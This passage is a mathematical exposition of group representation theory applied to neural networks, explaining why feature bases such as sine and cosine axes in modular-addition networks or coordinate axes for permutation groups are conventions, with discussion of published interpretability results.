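The equal second moments also affect how a network learns. *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks* (Gallev, Shahverdi and Flinth, 2026) studies a linear model that weights three inputs by w1, w2 and w3 and sums them. The training data include all three cyclic shifts of each example, with the same label. As with four objects, the weight vector has a constant part and a zero-sum part, which lies in a plane. The shifts rotate this plane by thirds of a turn, so it is an irrep, here of complex type.

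On the zero-sum plane, the second-moment matrix of the data is βI for some number β. The correlation between inputs and labels has no component in the plane, because the labels are the same for all shifts. Under gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the zero-sum part z of the weights therefore obeys

dz/dt = −2βz

if the loss is the mean squared error. This equation shrinks z without turning it. The ratio (w1 − w2)/(w1 + w2 − 2w3), which determines the line on which z lies, should keep its initial value throughout training.

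Gallev and colleagues tested this on four random data points with random labels, which the shifts expanded to twelve. In six training runs of 150 steps, the ratio stayed constant almost to numerical precision. Without the shifted examples, its deviation from the initial value changed by several orders of magnitude. An analyst who looked at the weights during training would find a definite direction in the irreducible plane, but it would come from the random initialisation.

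The effect depends on the loss. Mean squared error depends on the inputs only through their second moments and their correlation with the labels. Losses such as the logistic loss also depend on higher moments. For these losses and finite groups, Gallev and colleagues prove that symmetric data create no new conserved quantities, except at exceptional initialisations.

### For real type, the matrices span the whole matrix space

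If an irrep of dimension d is of real type, the matrices ρ(g) span the space of all d×d matrices. The proof goes through the averages of products of matrix entries. For any matrix A, the average of ρ(g)Aρ(g)ᵀ over the group is equivariant, so it is a scalar matrix. It has the same trace as A, so it must be (tr A/d)·I. Now let A have a 1 in row j and column l and 0 elsewhere. The entry of ρ(g)Aρ(g)ᵀ in row i and column k is then ρ(g)_ij ρ(g)_kl. Hence

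(1/|G|) Σ_g ρ(g)_ij ρ(g)_kl = 1/d if i = k and j = l, and 0 otherwise.

The d² entries are thus nonzero, mutually orthogonal functions of g, so they are linearly independent. The matrices ρ(g) therefore span the whole matrix space, because otherwise some weighted sum of their entries, with fixed weights that are not all zero, would be 0 for every g. Etingof and colleagues call the general result behind this the density theorem.

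For S_4 acting on V, the 24 matrices span a nine-dimensional space. A layer that stores ρ(g) so that later layers can read any entry linearly needs all nine dimensions. Rotations of the plane need two dimensions instead of four, because their entries satisfy ρ_11 = ρ_22 and ρ_12 = −ρ_21 for every angle. In general, the span has dimension d²/2 for complex type and d²/4 for quaternionic type.

The projection onto any axis of V is therefore a weighted sum of the matrices ρ(g). For example, the projection onto u1 is ½I − ½ρ((12)), since (12) has the matrix diag(−1, 1, 1) in the basis u1, u2, u3. But such sums exist for every axis, so they don't single one out, and none of these projections is equivariant.

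### Fixing the matrices fixes the basis

One could object that the basis of an irrep is not arbitrary. Suppose a textbook lists the matrices of V, with diag(−1, 1, 1) for (12) and specific entries for the other 23 permutations. Only one orthonormal basis, up to an overall sign, produces this list, so the irrep may seem to have a preferred basis.

Schur's lemma implies that the matrices of an irreducible representation of real type determine the basis up to a scalar. Let the columns of B and B′ be two bases in which every symmetry has the same matrix, so that B⁻¹ρ(g)B = B′⁻¹ρ(g)B′ for every g. Then B′B⁻¹ commutes with every ρ(g), so by Schur's lemma it is a scalar λ, and B′ = λB. If both bases are orthonormal, λ is 1 or −1.

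The group does not determine the list of matrices ρ(g). For any orthogonal matrix Q, the matrices Q⁻¹ρ(g)Q satisfy the same multiplication rules and describe the same irrep in another orthonormal basis. The orthonormal bases form a family with three continuous parameters in three dimensions and six in four. Two of these bases give the same list only if they differ by an overall sign, so choosing a list amounts to choosing a basis up to sign.

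V has at least two convenient lists. In the basis u1, u2, u3, the permutations that leave object 4 in place mix only the first two coordinates, which is useful for someone who builds up S_4 from the permutations of three objects. Another orthonormal basis is

w1 = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2
w2 = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2
w3 = (1, −1, −1, 1)/2

The swap (12) fixes w1 and sends w2 to −w3 and w3 to −w2. The swap (34) also fixes w1 and exchanges w2 and w3. In this basis, every permutation's matrix has exactly one nonzero entry, 1 or −1, in each row and column, whereas in the first basis the matrix of (34) contains 1/3 and 2√2/3. People calculating by hand may well prefer this basis. Its matrices are simple because S_4 permutes the three lines through w1, w2 and w3, but none of these lines is special compared with the other two.

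For complex and quaternionic type, even a complete list of matrices leaves some freedom. In the example of the quaternion group, the basis 1, i, j, k and the basis

(1 + i)/√2, (i − 1)/√2, (j − k)/√2, (j + k)/√2

give the same eight matrices, because right multiplication by (1 + i)/√2 turns the first basis into the second and commutes with the group. Any other quaternion of length 1 would work equally well.

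A similar ambiguity appears in networks that learn an irrep from data. Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonics of Learning*, study models with complex weights whose output does not change when a finite group acts on the input. They prove that, under certain conditions, each block of weights has the form

W(g) = W′ρ(g)†,

where ρ is an irrep, † is the conjugate transpose and W′ is a matrix that the theorem leaves open. Invariance therefore determines the weights only up to a linear transformation. The theorem leaves the basis for ρ open too.

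Marchetti and colleagues could still recover the group. They fixed the weights of the identity element to be the identity matrix, which removes W′. To find the product of g and h, they looked for the element whose weights are closest to W(g)W(h). A change of orthonormal basis affects all these matrices in the same way and leaves the distances between them unchanged. The method recovered the correct multiplication tables for three groups of six or eight elements, including the group of permutations of three objects. So a network's weights can contain the full structure of a group even though no particular basis is involved.

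### Several copies of the same irrep

So far each irrep has occurred once in the activation space. Suppose now that an irrep U of real type occurs m times. An activation vector then consists of m parts x_1, …, x_m, each in U, and g acts on every part by the same matrix ρ(g). An equivariant map T consists of m² maps between the copies, each of which is equivariant and hence a scalar. Its effect is

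(Tx)_i = Σ_j t_ij x_j,

and the numbers t_ij can be anything. The commutant is therefore the set of all m×m matrices.

This makes the division into copies arbitrary as well. For any numbers c_1, …, c_m that are not all zero, the vectors (c_1 x, …, c_m x), with x ranging over U, form an invariant subspace on which the group acts exactly as on U. If m is 2 or more, there are infinitely many of these subspaces. This is why every line of the plane was invariant in the earlier example with two copies of the sign representation.

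Repeated copies are common in networks. A layer that stores 64 numbers for each of four objects contains V 64 times, and one can replace the 64 numbers by any invertible mixture of them, as long as the mixture is the same for every object. Sverdlov and colleagues describe another case, the n×n matrices on which S_n acts by permuting rows and columns together. A graph neural network, for instance, receives such a matrix with an entry for each pair of nodes. For n ≥ 4, the zero-sum irrep occurs three times in this space:

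- as the diagonal matrices whose entries sum to zero,
- as the matrices with constant rows and zero-sum columns,
- as the matrices with constant columns and zero-sum rows.

Any mixture of these three copies would do just as well, even though the three look natural on paper. For example, adding each matrix from the second list item to its transpose gives a set of symmetric matrices that is another copy. If swapping rows and columns also leaves the task unchanged, this extra symmetry separates symmetric from antisymmetric matrices. It singles out the antisymmetric copy, but the symmetric matrices still contain two copies with no preferred division between them. Under S_n alone, the whole space contains two copies of the trivial representation, three of the zero-sum irrep and one each of two larger irreps, so an equivariant linear layer has 2² + 3² + 1 + 1 = 15 free parameters.

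With repeated copies, an invariant distribution no longer has to vary equally in all directions. Each block E[x_i x_jᵀ] of the second-moment matrix is a scalar matrix s_ij·I, and the numbers s_ij can differ, so the data may have more variance in some copies than in others. If the matrix of the s_ij has m different eigenvalues, its eigenvectors determine a particular division into copies. But every eigenvalue of the full second-moment matrix occurs at least d times, so the variance can't single out a subspace of fewer than d dimensions. For complex type, Gallev and colleagues show that the blocks between different copies can also contain a multiple of J.

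### The 16-dimensional block of functions on S_5

Networks that take group elements as inputs contain many repeated copies, because each activation is a function on the group. S_5, the group of permutations of five objects, has 120 elements, so the functions on it form a 120-dimensional space. Let ρ be its four-dimensional irrep on the lists of five numbers with sum zero, which is also called the standard irrep. Its matrix coefficients are the functions

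f(g) = ⟨a, ρ(g)b⟩

for vectors a and b in R^4. Together they span a 16-dimensional block, with the 16 entries of ρ(g) as a basis. (The entries are linearly independent because ρ is of real type.) Marchetti and colleagues describe the Fourier transform on a group as the map that splits functions into one such block for each irrep. The irreps of S_5 have dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, and the squares of these numbers add up to 120.

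Multiplication from the left by h turns f(g) into f(h⁻¹g). For a matrix coefficient, this gives

⟨a, ρ(h⁻¹)ρ(g)b⟩ = ⟨ρ(h)a, ρ(g)b⟩,

so left multiplication changes a and leaves b alone. For a fixed nonzero b, the functions with all possible a therefore form an invariant subspace of four dimensions, which is a copy of ρ. Any four linearly independent choices of b divide the block into four copies. If b runs through the four basis vectors, the copies are the columns of ρ(g), and in a different basis ρ(g) has different columns. So under left multiplication the block splits in infinitely many ways, and the group gives no reason to prefer one.

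The task of multiplying two permutations is also symmetric under right multiplication, which replaces b by ρ(k)b. A copy with a fixed b is then no longer invariant, and the whole block becomes irreducible. To see this, we write each function in the block as f(g) = Σ_ij B_ij ρ(g)_ij, where B is a 4×4 matrix of weights. Left multiplication by h and right multiplication by k together turn B into ρ(h)Bρ(k)ᵀ. Suppose an invariant subspace contains a nonzero B. Since the matrices ρ(h) span all 4×4 matrices, the subspace also contains XBY for all 4×4 matrices X and Y. If B_ij is nonzero, we can choose X to move row i to any row and Y to move column j to any column, so that all other entries of XBY are zero. The subspace therefore contains, for each of the 16 positions, a matrix whose only nonzero entry is in that position, and these matrices span the block.

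Under left multiplication alone, the smallest invariant units have four dimensions, and the division between them is arbitrary. When right multiplication is included as well, the smallest invariant unit has 16 dimensions, and an invariant distribution on it must have equal variance in all 16.

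## The circle: why sine and cosine are a convention

Blocks of 16 dimensions arise because the result of multiplying permutations depends on their order. When order doesn't matter, as in addition, the irreps are much smaller. A network that adds numbers modulo n typically stores each number as a point on a circle, with a cosine and a sine as its coordinates. These two axes are a convention, as are the axes of V, but for a different reason.

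### Characters of abelian groups

A group is abelian if gh = hg for all elements g and h. The standard example is the cyclic group Z_n, the integers 0 to n − 1 under addition modulo n. On a 12-hour clock, for instance, 9 + 5 = 2.

Every complex irrep of an abelian group is one-dimensional. Since ρ(h)ρ(g) = ρ(hg) = ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h), each matrix ρ(h) is an equivariant map, so by Schur's lemma it is a scalar. Scalars preserve every line, so an irreducible space must be a line.

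Such an irrep is a character, a function χ from the group to the complex numbers with χ(gh) = χ(g)χ(h). On Z_n, adding 1 to itself n times gives 0, so χ(1)ⁿ = 1. There are n complex numbers with this property, and they give the n characters

χ_k(x) = e^{2πikx/n}, for k = 0, 1, …, n − 1.

In the character χ_k, k is the frequency. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, attributes the tractability of modular addition to these characters, which satisfy χ_k(x + c) = χ_k(c)χ_k(x). Adding c to x multiplies χ_k(x) by χ_k(c), which does not depend on x, so χ_k is a closed coordinate with complex values.

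### The real plane and its two complex lines

Activations are real, so a network has to store the real and imaginary parts of a character separately. With θ = 2πkx/n, these are cos θ and sin θ. Adding c to x turns the point (cos θ, sin θ) through the angle α = 2πkc/n, which is multiplication by the matrix

R(α) = [[cos α, −sin α], [sin α, cos α]].

A rotation moves every real line through the origin unless its angle is a multiple of 180°, so the plane is irreducible over the real numbers except when k is 0 or n/2. In those two cases the character is already real and needs only one dimension: it is constant for k = 0 and (−1)^x for k = n/2.

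Over the complex numbers, the plane splits. Multiplying out gives

R(α)(1, −i) = e^{iα}(1, −i) and R(α)(1, i) = e^{−iα}(1, i).

The lines through (1, −i) and (1, i) are the only invariant ones, because a 2×2 matrix with two different eigenvalues has exactly two lines of eigenvectors, so the group determines both lines. In coordinates along these lines, a real activation (a, b) is described by the single complex number z = a + ib, which a rotation multiplies by e^{iα}. The coordinate on the other line is the complex conjugate of z and adds no information.

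However, the group does not determine a particular vector on either line. If we replace (1, −i) by e^{iφ}(1, −i), its real part changes from (1, 0) to (cos φ, sin φ) and its imaginary part from (0, −1) to (sin φ, −cos φ). Choosing a vector on the complex line amounts to choosing perpendicular axes in the real plane, so the group does not determine those axes either.

The same reasoning limits the real irreps of every finite abelian group to one or two dimensions. Over the complex numbers, such an irrep has an invariant line, which contains a nonzero vector a + ib with a and b real. Each ρ(g) multiplies this vector by a complex number, so it sends a and b to real linear combinations of a and b. The real span of a and b is therefore invariant, and in an irrep it is the whole space.

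### Shifting the phase

Suppose that one analyst measures angles from the point for x = 0 and another starts at the angle φ. The first uses the coordinates cos θ and sin θ, and the second uses cos(θ − φ) and sin(θ − φ). When a symmetry adds α to θ, the second analyst's coordinates become

cos(θ + α − φ) = cos α · cos(θ − φ) − sin α · sin(θ − φ)
sin(θ + α − φ) = sin α · cos(θ − φ) + cos α · sin(θ − φ).

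The coefficients do not contain φ, so both analysts write down the same matrix R(α) for every symmetry. This happens because the matrices that commute with every R(α), called the commutant, are those of the form aI + bJ, where J is the quarter-turn, and these include all rotations. With φ = 90°, the second analyst's cosine is the first one's sine. Only a reversal of direction changes the matrices; for example, the coordinates cos θ and −sin θ give R(−α).

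The identity of the group, 0, has no special role in the task of adding, so cosine, the coordinate along the activation for x = 0, is not special either. If we relabel the first input from x to x + c, the second from y to y + d, and the answer from x + y to x + y + c + d, the addition table stays the same, but the first input that was labelled 0 is now labelled c. An analyst can still measure from 0, just as an analyst of V can start with objects 1 and 2.

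### How the circle differs from V

Two facts distinguish the circle from the three-dimensional irrep V of S_4 and from the four-dimensional zero-sum irrep of S_5.

Turning the axes on the circle leaves every matrix unchanged. In V, Schur's lemma implies that the only change of orthonormal axes that does this is reversing all of them at once.

The circle has one-dimensional features once complex numbers are allowed, but V still has none. The matrices ρ(g) of an irrep of real type span all real d×d matrices, so with complex coefficients they span all complex ones. If every ρ(g) preserved a complex line, so would every complex d×d matrix, which is impossible when d > 1. Each of the 24 permutations therefore has complex eigenvectors in V, but no eigenvector is common to all of them.

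An irrep can have one of these two properties of the circle without the other. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of 21 elements with two three-dimensional complex irreps, each the conjugate of the other. Written with real numbers, the pair forms a six-dimensional irrep of complex type. One can shift its phase without changing any matrix, as on the circle, but over the complex numbers it splits into two three-dimensional spaces and contains no invariant line.

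### One reflection and many

The dihedral group D_n lies between the circle and V. It consists of the n rotations and n reflections that are symmetries of a regular polygon with n sides.

The reflection that sends θ to −θ leaves cos θ alone and reverses sin θ, so its matrix is diag(1, −1). If this were the only symmetry, both axes would be invariant, and "even" and "odd" would be good names for two natural features. But following this reflection by a rotation through α gives another one, which sends θ to α − θ and has its mirror line at the angle α/2. Under this reflection, the cosine becomes

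cos(α − θ) = cos α · cos θ + sin α · sin θ,

which depends on the sine unless α is a multiple of 180°. The n mirror lines lie 180°/n apart, and the smallest rotation moves each to the next but one. For n ≥ 3, every line in the plane therefore moves under some member of the group.

Reflections also remove the two complex lines, because diag(1, −1) exchanges (1, −i) and (1, i). The irreducible plane now has real type: a reflection turns J into −J, so aI + bJ commutes with it only if b = 0. If we turn the axes by φ, the matrix diag(1, −1) becomes

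[[cos 2φ, −sin 2φ], [−sin 2φ, −cos 2φ]],

which is the same matrix only if φ is 0° or 180°. So a two-dimensional irrep can behave just like V, and the difference between the circle and V does not come from the number of dimensions alone.

The permutations of three objects are a concrete example, since S_3 and D_3 are the same group. He and colleagues write its two-dimensional irrep in the basis of the two complex lines. The three even permutations then have diagonal matrices, with entries 1, e^{2πi/3} and e^{−2πi/3}. The three swaps have zeros on the diagonal because each exchanges the two lines.

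According to *Steerable Partial Differential Operators for Equivariant Neural Networks* (2021), the two-dimensional irreps of D_n, the symmetry group of a regular n-gon, have frequencies from 1 up to the largest whole number not above (n − 1)/2. There are also two one-dimensional irreps when n is odd and four when n is even. The symmetry group of a square therefore has one plane and four lines, and a feature on one of those lines is as natural as parity is for S_4.

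| Group and real space | Changes of orthonormal axes that leave every matrix the same | Smallest invariant subspaces over the complex numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Z_n on a plane it rotates | Every rotation | Two lines |
| D_n on the same plane | An overall sign | The whole plane |
| S_4 on V | An overall sign | The whole three-dimensional space |
| Quaternion group on R^4 | Right multiplication by any quaternion of length 1 | Infinitely many two-dimensional spaces |
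| Group of 21 elements on R^6 | A shift of phase | Two three-dimensional spaces |

### Sines and cosines in modular addition networks

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113. Chughtai and colleagues report that the embeddings of the inputs a and b contained the cosines and sines of ωa and ωb, where ω = 2πk/113 for certain frequencies k. A later layer contained cos(ω(a + b)) and sin(ω(a + b)), and the score of a candidate answer c was a sum of terms proportional to cos(ω(a + b − c)).

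These findings show that the network uses the planes, but not that the cosine and sine axes are special within them. Any combination p cos θ + q sin θ equals r cos(θ − φ) for some r and φ, so an embedding that contains the cosine and the sine also contains every other phase. The final scores do not depend on the axes either, because cos(ω(a + b − c)) is half the trace of a rotation matrix, and the trace is the same in every basis.

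Any preference for one axis would have to show up in individual neurons. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained 512 ReLU neurons on the full table of addition modulo 23. Each neuron's input weights came to follow a single cosine, α cos(ωj + φ), where j is the input number, and its output weights followed a cosine of the same frequency with phase 2φ. All 11 possible frequencies occurred. Each neuron had its own axis, but neurons of the same frequency had no common axis, because their phases were spread almost uniformly over the circle. The averages of cos(mφ) and sin(mφ) over these neurons were close to zero for m = 1, 2, 3 and 4.

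The network benefits from this spread. He and colleagues found that the trained network kept perfect accuracy when they replaced ReLU by squaring, which makes the calculation tractable. For inputs x and y, a neuron with phase φ then adds to the score of answer j an amount proportional to

cos²(ω(x − y)/2) · [cos(ω(x + y − j)) + 2cos(ωj + 2φ) + cos(ω(x + y + j) + 4φ)].

The first term in the brackets is largest at the correct answer and does not contain φ. The other two terms are noise, and they cancel across neurons of equal strength if the sums of e^{2iφ} and e^{4iφ} are both zero. Phases of 0°, 60° and 120° satisfy both conditions, and so do 10°, 70° and 130°.

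If neurons have only phases of 0° and 90°, each one depends on only the cosine or the sine of each input, and the term with 4φ does not cancel at all. The total is then the same for j and −j, so the network could not distinguish an answer of 5 from an answer of 18, which is −5 modulo 23. The calculation needs more than the sine and cosine axes, but the set of phases can start at any angle.

Symmetry accounts for part of the observed spread. Relabelling every input x as x + c and every answer z as z + 2c preserves the addition table and shifts each neuron's phase by a multiple of 360°/23. If the random initial weights and the training method treat all labels alike, phases that differ by such a step are equally likely. The averages for m = 1 to 4 must then be zero in expectation. But this argument does not determine how the phases are distributed between steps. It also applies across many training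 runs, so within one run the neurons might still influence each other and end up with a common phase.

### A proof for abelian groups of odd order

In their later paper, He and colleagues extended the experiment to other abelian groups. They trained 1,024 neurons with squared activations on Z_3 ⊕ Z_5, the group of pairs added modulo 3 in the first entry and modulo 5 in the second. This group is equivalent to Z_15, and its 14 non-trivial characters form seven conjugate pairs, one for each real plane. Every neuron converged to a single plane, and the planes occurred about equally often. Each neuron had separate weights for the two inputs. Across neurons, the two input phases were uniform over the circle and independent of each other, and the output phase was their sum.

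Their Theorem 5.1 proves a version of this result under the following conditions:

- The group is finite and abelian, and no character except the trivial one is its own conjugate. This holds exactly when the number of elements is odd.
- Both inputs share the same weights, and the activation function is squaring.
- The initial input and output weights of each neuron are independent and uniform on the unit sphere.
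- Training follows gradient flow on the sphere over the complete table, with an approximation of the cross-entropy loss that is accurate when the scores are small.

Each neuron's input weights then converge to a multiple of Re(uχ(g)) and its output weights to a multiple of Re(u²χ(g)), where χ is a character and u is a complex number of length 1 that represents the phase. Across neurons, χ is uniform over the non-trivial characters, u is uniform over the circle, and the two are independent. In a wide network, the correct answer gets the highest score for every pair of inputs.

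The proof shows that the final phases are uniform because the initial phases are. Under the approximate loss, each neuron evolves separately. The speed at which its input phase φ turns depends on the sizes of its Fourier coefficients and on the difference 2φ − ψ, where ψ is the output phase. Adding δ to φ and 2δ to ψ changes none of these quantities, so the final phase is the initial phase plus an amount that does not depend on where on the circle the neuron started.

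This works for every δ, including shifts smaller than a relabelling of the group could produce, so the approximate equations have more symmetry than the addition table. The uniform distribution comes from the initialisation, and training gives no phase an advantage. If the initial phases were clustered, the final phases would generally be uneven too.

The theorem does not cover all the experiments. The network trained on Z_3 ⊕ Z_5 did not share weights between its inputs, and the one trained on addition modulo 23 used ReLU. He and colleagues also prove that the approximate and exact losses lead to similar weights, but only over a fixed span of training time, while the theorem describes the limit of infinite time.

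Groups of even order have characters that take only the values 1 and −1, and these need separate treatment. He and colleagues trained a network on Z_2 ⊕ Z_3 ⊕ Z_5, which has 29 non-trivial characters. Of these, 28 form 14 conjugate pairs, and the remaining one depends only on whether the first entry is 0 or 1. This character spans an invariant real line, as parity does in S_4. Neurons that learned it had a real Fourier coefficient, whose sign could vary but which had no free phase.

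With other activation functions and losses, a neuron may not even specialise in a single plane. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, studies one ReLU neuron trained with the exact cross-entropy loss on addition modulo a prime p ≥ 5. In the simplest example, the neuron initially responds only to the pair 0 + 0. Gradient flow lowers that response to zero, and the weights then stop changing. Each of the three weight vectors ends up as a constant plus a multiple of a spike at 0. After its mean is subtracted, its squared length is split equally among the (p − 1)/2 planes. Nearby starting points behave similarly, so this kind of failure has a positive probability under Gaussian initialisation.

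A spike at 0 is a sum of cosines with phase 0, so Memana's neuron picks out the cosine axis in every plane. But this is only because the example puts the spike at 0. Relabelling the inputs and answers gives an equally valid example with the input spike at any other number and correspondingly different phases.

Relabelling can also mix the planes themselves. Doubling every number modulo 5 preserves the addition table, since 2x + 2y = 2(x + y), and it exchanges the planes of frequencies 1 and 2. Under addition alone, these planes are the only invariant subspaces of the four-dimensional space of zero-sum functions on Z_5, apart from zero and the whole space. If doubling also counts as a symmetry, neither plane is invariant, and the four-dimensional space is irreducible. It has real type, because the average squared trace over the 20 relabellings x ↦ ux + c is (16 + 4)/20 = 1. Similarly, multiplication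 modulo 23 permutes the 11 planes of addition modulo 23 and makes their 22-dimensional sum irreducible. Yet each of the network's 512 neurons settled into just one of these planes.

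## Sets of directions that a finite group permutes

A group can permute lines just as multiplication modulo 23 permutes planes. Instead of one invariant line, we can therefore look for a finite set of lines that every symmetry permutes. A feature along one of these lines is generally not closed under the group by itself. But if we measure along unit vectors in an orthogonal representation, each symmetry turns every coordinate into plus or minus a coordinate from the same set. In the three-dimensional irrep V of S_4, for example, every permutation turns a comparison of two objects into another such comparison.

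### Orbits and stabilisers of lines

The orbit of a line ℓ is the set of all lines ρ(g)ℓ, and the stabiliser of ℓ is the subgroup H of elements g with ρ(g)ℓ = ℓ. Two elements g and g′ send ℓ to the same line exactly when g⁻¹g′ is in H, so the lines in the orbit correspond to the cosets of H. The orbit therefore contains |G|/|H| different lines, which is the index of H, as Ganzhinov (2022) notes in *Highly symmetric lines*.

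In a real orthogonal representation, each h in H multiplies the vectors on ℓ by a sign σ(h) = ±1. The elements with sign 1 form the stabiliser K of a vector on ℓ, and K is either all of H or half of it. For the line through u1 = (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2, H consists of the identity, (12), (34) and (12)(34), and K consists of the identity and (34). These sizes give the 24/4 = 6 lines and 24/2 = 12 vectors counted earlier.

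Every line has a finite orbit when the group is finite, so a finite orbit doesn't make a line special. Ganzhinov uses a stricter test, based on whether the stabiliser H determines the line ℓ. The vectors x with ρ(h)x = σ(h)x for every h in H form a subspace that contains ℓ. If this subspace is ℓ itself, the line is isolated, meaning that any small tilt would lose some of its symmetry. If the subspace is larger, we can tilt ℓ within it and every element of H still preserves the new line.

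The line through u2 = (1, 1, −2, 0)/√6 is not isolated. Its stabiliser contains only the identity and (12), which fix every vector whose first two entries are equal, such as (1, 1, −1.9, −0.1), so the 12 lines in its orbit are one of infinitely many similar sets. An irrep has only finitely many isolated lines, because a finite group has finitely many subgroups, each subgroup has finitely many sign rules σ, and each pair of a subgroup and a sign rule determines at most one isolated line.

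### Thirteen isolated lines for four objects

We can find all the isolated lines in V directly. Let H be the stabiliser of the line through x. We put two objects in the same block if some element of H moves one to the other.

If every element of H fixes x, then x is constant on each block. H also fixes every other zero-sum list that is constant on each block. These lists form a line only if there are exactly two blocks, in which case x has one value on the first block and another on the second.

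If some element of H reverses x, then the entries in each block have the same absolute value, and half of the nonzero ones are negative. Rescaling each block separately doesn't change the signs σ(h), so the line is isolated only if x is nonzero on a single block. Up to scale, x is then 1 on some objects, −1 on equally many and 0 on the others.

Conversely, every list of either kind spans an isolated line. With four objects this gives three orbits.

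| Line through | Lines in the orbit | Stabiliser | What the coordinate compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 3 | The 8 permutations that preserve the division into {1, 2} and {3, 4} | Two objects with the other two |
| (3, −1, −1, −1) | 4 | The 6 permutations that fix object 1 | One object with the other three |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 6 | The identity, (12), (34) and (12)(34) | One object with one other |

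The number of lines can differ from the number of subgroups that stabilise them. PlanetMath's *subgroups of S4* lists only three subgroups of the kind in the last row, because each stabilises two lines. The subgroup in the table stabilises the line through (1, −1, 0, 0) and the line through (0, 0, 1, −1), but acts on them with different signs.

The 13 lines are the rotation axes of a cube. In coordinates along w1 = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, w2 = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 and w3 = (1, −1, −1, 1)/2, the four vectors e_i − (1,1,1,1)/4 become

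(½, ½, ½), (½, −½, −½), (−½, ½, −½) and (−½, −½, ½).

These are four of the eight corners of a cube, and they form a regular tetrahedron. In *Finite tight frames and some applications*, Cotfas and Gazeau (2008) obtain the opposite four corners as the orbit of one vector under the 12 rotations of a tetrahedron. The vector e1 − e2 has coordinates (0, 1, 1) and points to the middle of an edge of the cube, while w1, w2 and w3 point to the centres of three of its faces.

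Each of the three sets is enough to describe every vector in V. Cotfas and Gazeau prove that if t_1, …, t_M are unit vectors along the M lines in an orbit of a d-dimensional orthogonal irrep, then

v = (d/M) Σ_i ⟨v, t_i⟩ t_i

for every vector v. This is the formula for an orthonormal basis, except for the factor d/M, which corrects for having more lines than dimensions. A set with this property is a tight frame. Along the four corner lines, the coordinates of a mean-subtracted list of scores are proportional to its entries. They always sum to zero, so any three of them determine the fourth.

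The set that describes a vector with the fewest directions depends on the vector. The activation vector (3, −1, −1, −1) lies along one corner line but equals 2w1 + 2w2 + 2w3. The vector (1, 1, −1, −1) is 2w1 but needs two corner vectors, and (1, −1, 0, 0) lies on one of the six difference lines but needs two vectors from either of the other sets. The symmetry of the task doesn't determine which of these inputs is most common. The frame property doesn't help to choose a set either, because Cotfas and Gazeau show that any finite union of orbits is also a tight frame.

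### Signed permutation matrices

S_4 permutes the basis w1, w2, w3 up to sign, so its matrices in this basis are signed permutation matrices, which are permutation matrices where some of the 1s may be replaced by −1. Agrawal and Ostrowski (2023) use such matrices in *Densely Connected G-invariant Deep Neural Networks with Signed Permutation Representations* to build ReLU networks whose output does not change when a finite group acts on the input.

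Every signed permutation representation in which the group can move any axis to any other comes from a pair of subgroups K ≤ H, where K is all of H or half of it. H is the stabiliser of a line, and K is the stabiliser of a vector on that line. The dimension of the representation is the index of H in the group. For w1, H has eight elements and K has four: the identity, (12), (34) and (12)(34).

Agrawal and Ostrowski call these representations "irreducible", but they mean only that the set of axes does not split into smaller sets that the group maps to themselves. The ordinary permutation matrices on R^4 are irreducible in their sense, although (1,1,1,1) spans an invariant line.

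A group can't permute a basis of a linear irrep of two or more dimensions without sign changes. If K = H, we could choose one vector on each line so that the group permutes these vectors and therefore fixes their sum. According to *Topics on mathematical crystallography* (2014), this sum is zero whenever the action is irreducible, but the sum of basis vectors is never zero. A basis of a d-dimensional irrep that is permuted up to sign therefore requires a subgroup H of index d, and H must have a subgroup K of half its size.

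The lines of a permuted basis are always perpendicular. They form a single orbit, because every orbit in an irrep spans the whole space. The frame formula with M = d then becomes v = Σ_i ⟨v, t_i⟩ t_i, which holds for d unit vectors only if they are orthonormal.

### The permutations of five objects

If S_5 permuted four lines in its standard irrep, the four-dimensional space of zero-sum lists of five numbers, each of its 120 elements would act on the lines as one of 24 permutations. Some elements other than the identity would then map each line to itself. The elements that do this form a normal subgroup, one that stays the same when we relabel the five objects S_5 permutes.

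Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* that the only normal subgroups of S_5 are the trivial group, the alternating group A_5 of even permutations, and S_5 itself. All even permutations would therefore preserve every line, and all odd permutations would move the lines in the same way, so no orbit could have more than two lines. But the four lines have to form a single orbit, so no such set exists. Equivalently, S_5 has no subgroup of index 4.

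The smallest set therefore has at least five lines, and the five vectors e_i − (1,1,1,1,1)/5 give a set of this size. They point to the corners of a simplex, the four-dimensional counterpart of a tetrahedron. The stabiliser of each line is the copy of S_4 that leaves object i in place. (Stander and colleagues found neurons whose activity follows the cosets of these subgroups.)

The argument about blocks also works for five objects. It gives 40 isolated lines in four orbits:

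- 5 lines that compare one object with the other four,
- 10 that compare two objects with the other three,
- 10 that compare one object with one other,
- 15 that compare two objects with two others.

The larger irreps of S_5, of dimension five and six, have no permuted basis either, although S_5 does have subgroups of index 5 and 6. RWTH Aachen's *Character Table info for S5* lists the index-5 subgroups as copies of S_4, with 24 elements, and the index-6 subgroups as groups of 20 elements generated by a five-cycle and a four-cycle. Each subgroup has only one nontrivial sign rule σ, which must be parity because neither kind of subgroup lies inside A_5.

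In both cases, σ is thus the restriction of a sign rule ε on the whole of S_5, either the trivial one or parity. If t is a vector on one of the lines, the sum

Σ_g ε(g)ρ(g)t

is a combination of the basis vectors in which every coefficient is nonzero. Each ρ(k) multiplies this sum by ε(k), so the sum spans an invariant line, which an irrep of five or six dimensions doesn't have. No irrep of S_5 with more than one dimension therefore has a basis that the group permutes, even up to sign.

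### The icosahedron

Even a three-dimensional irrep of A_5 can lack a permuted basis. A_5 has two three-dimensional irreps. In each, its 60 elements act as the rotations of a regular icosahedron, but the two irreps match permutations to rotations differently.

*The Subgroup Lattice of A5* (Connor and Leemans, 2012) lists the maximal subgroups of A_5, which have 12, 10 and 6 elements and therefore indices 5, 6 and 10. An orbit with more than one line therefore has at least five. In an orbit of exactly five, each line's stabiliser would be a copy of A_4, the subgroup with 12 elements. But A_4 contains eight 120° rotations about four different axes, and each rotation preserves only its own axis, so no line is preserved by all of A_4. The smallest possible set therefore has six lines.

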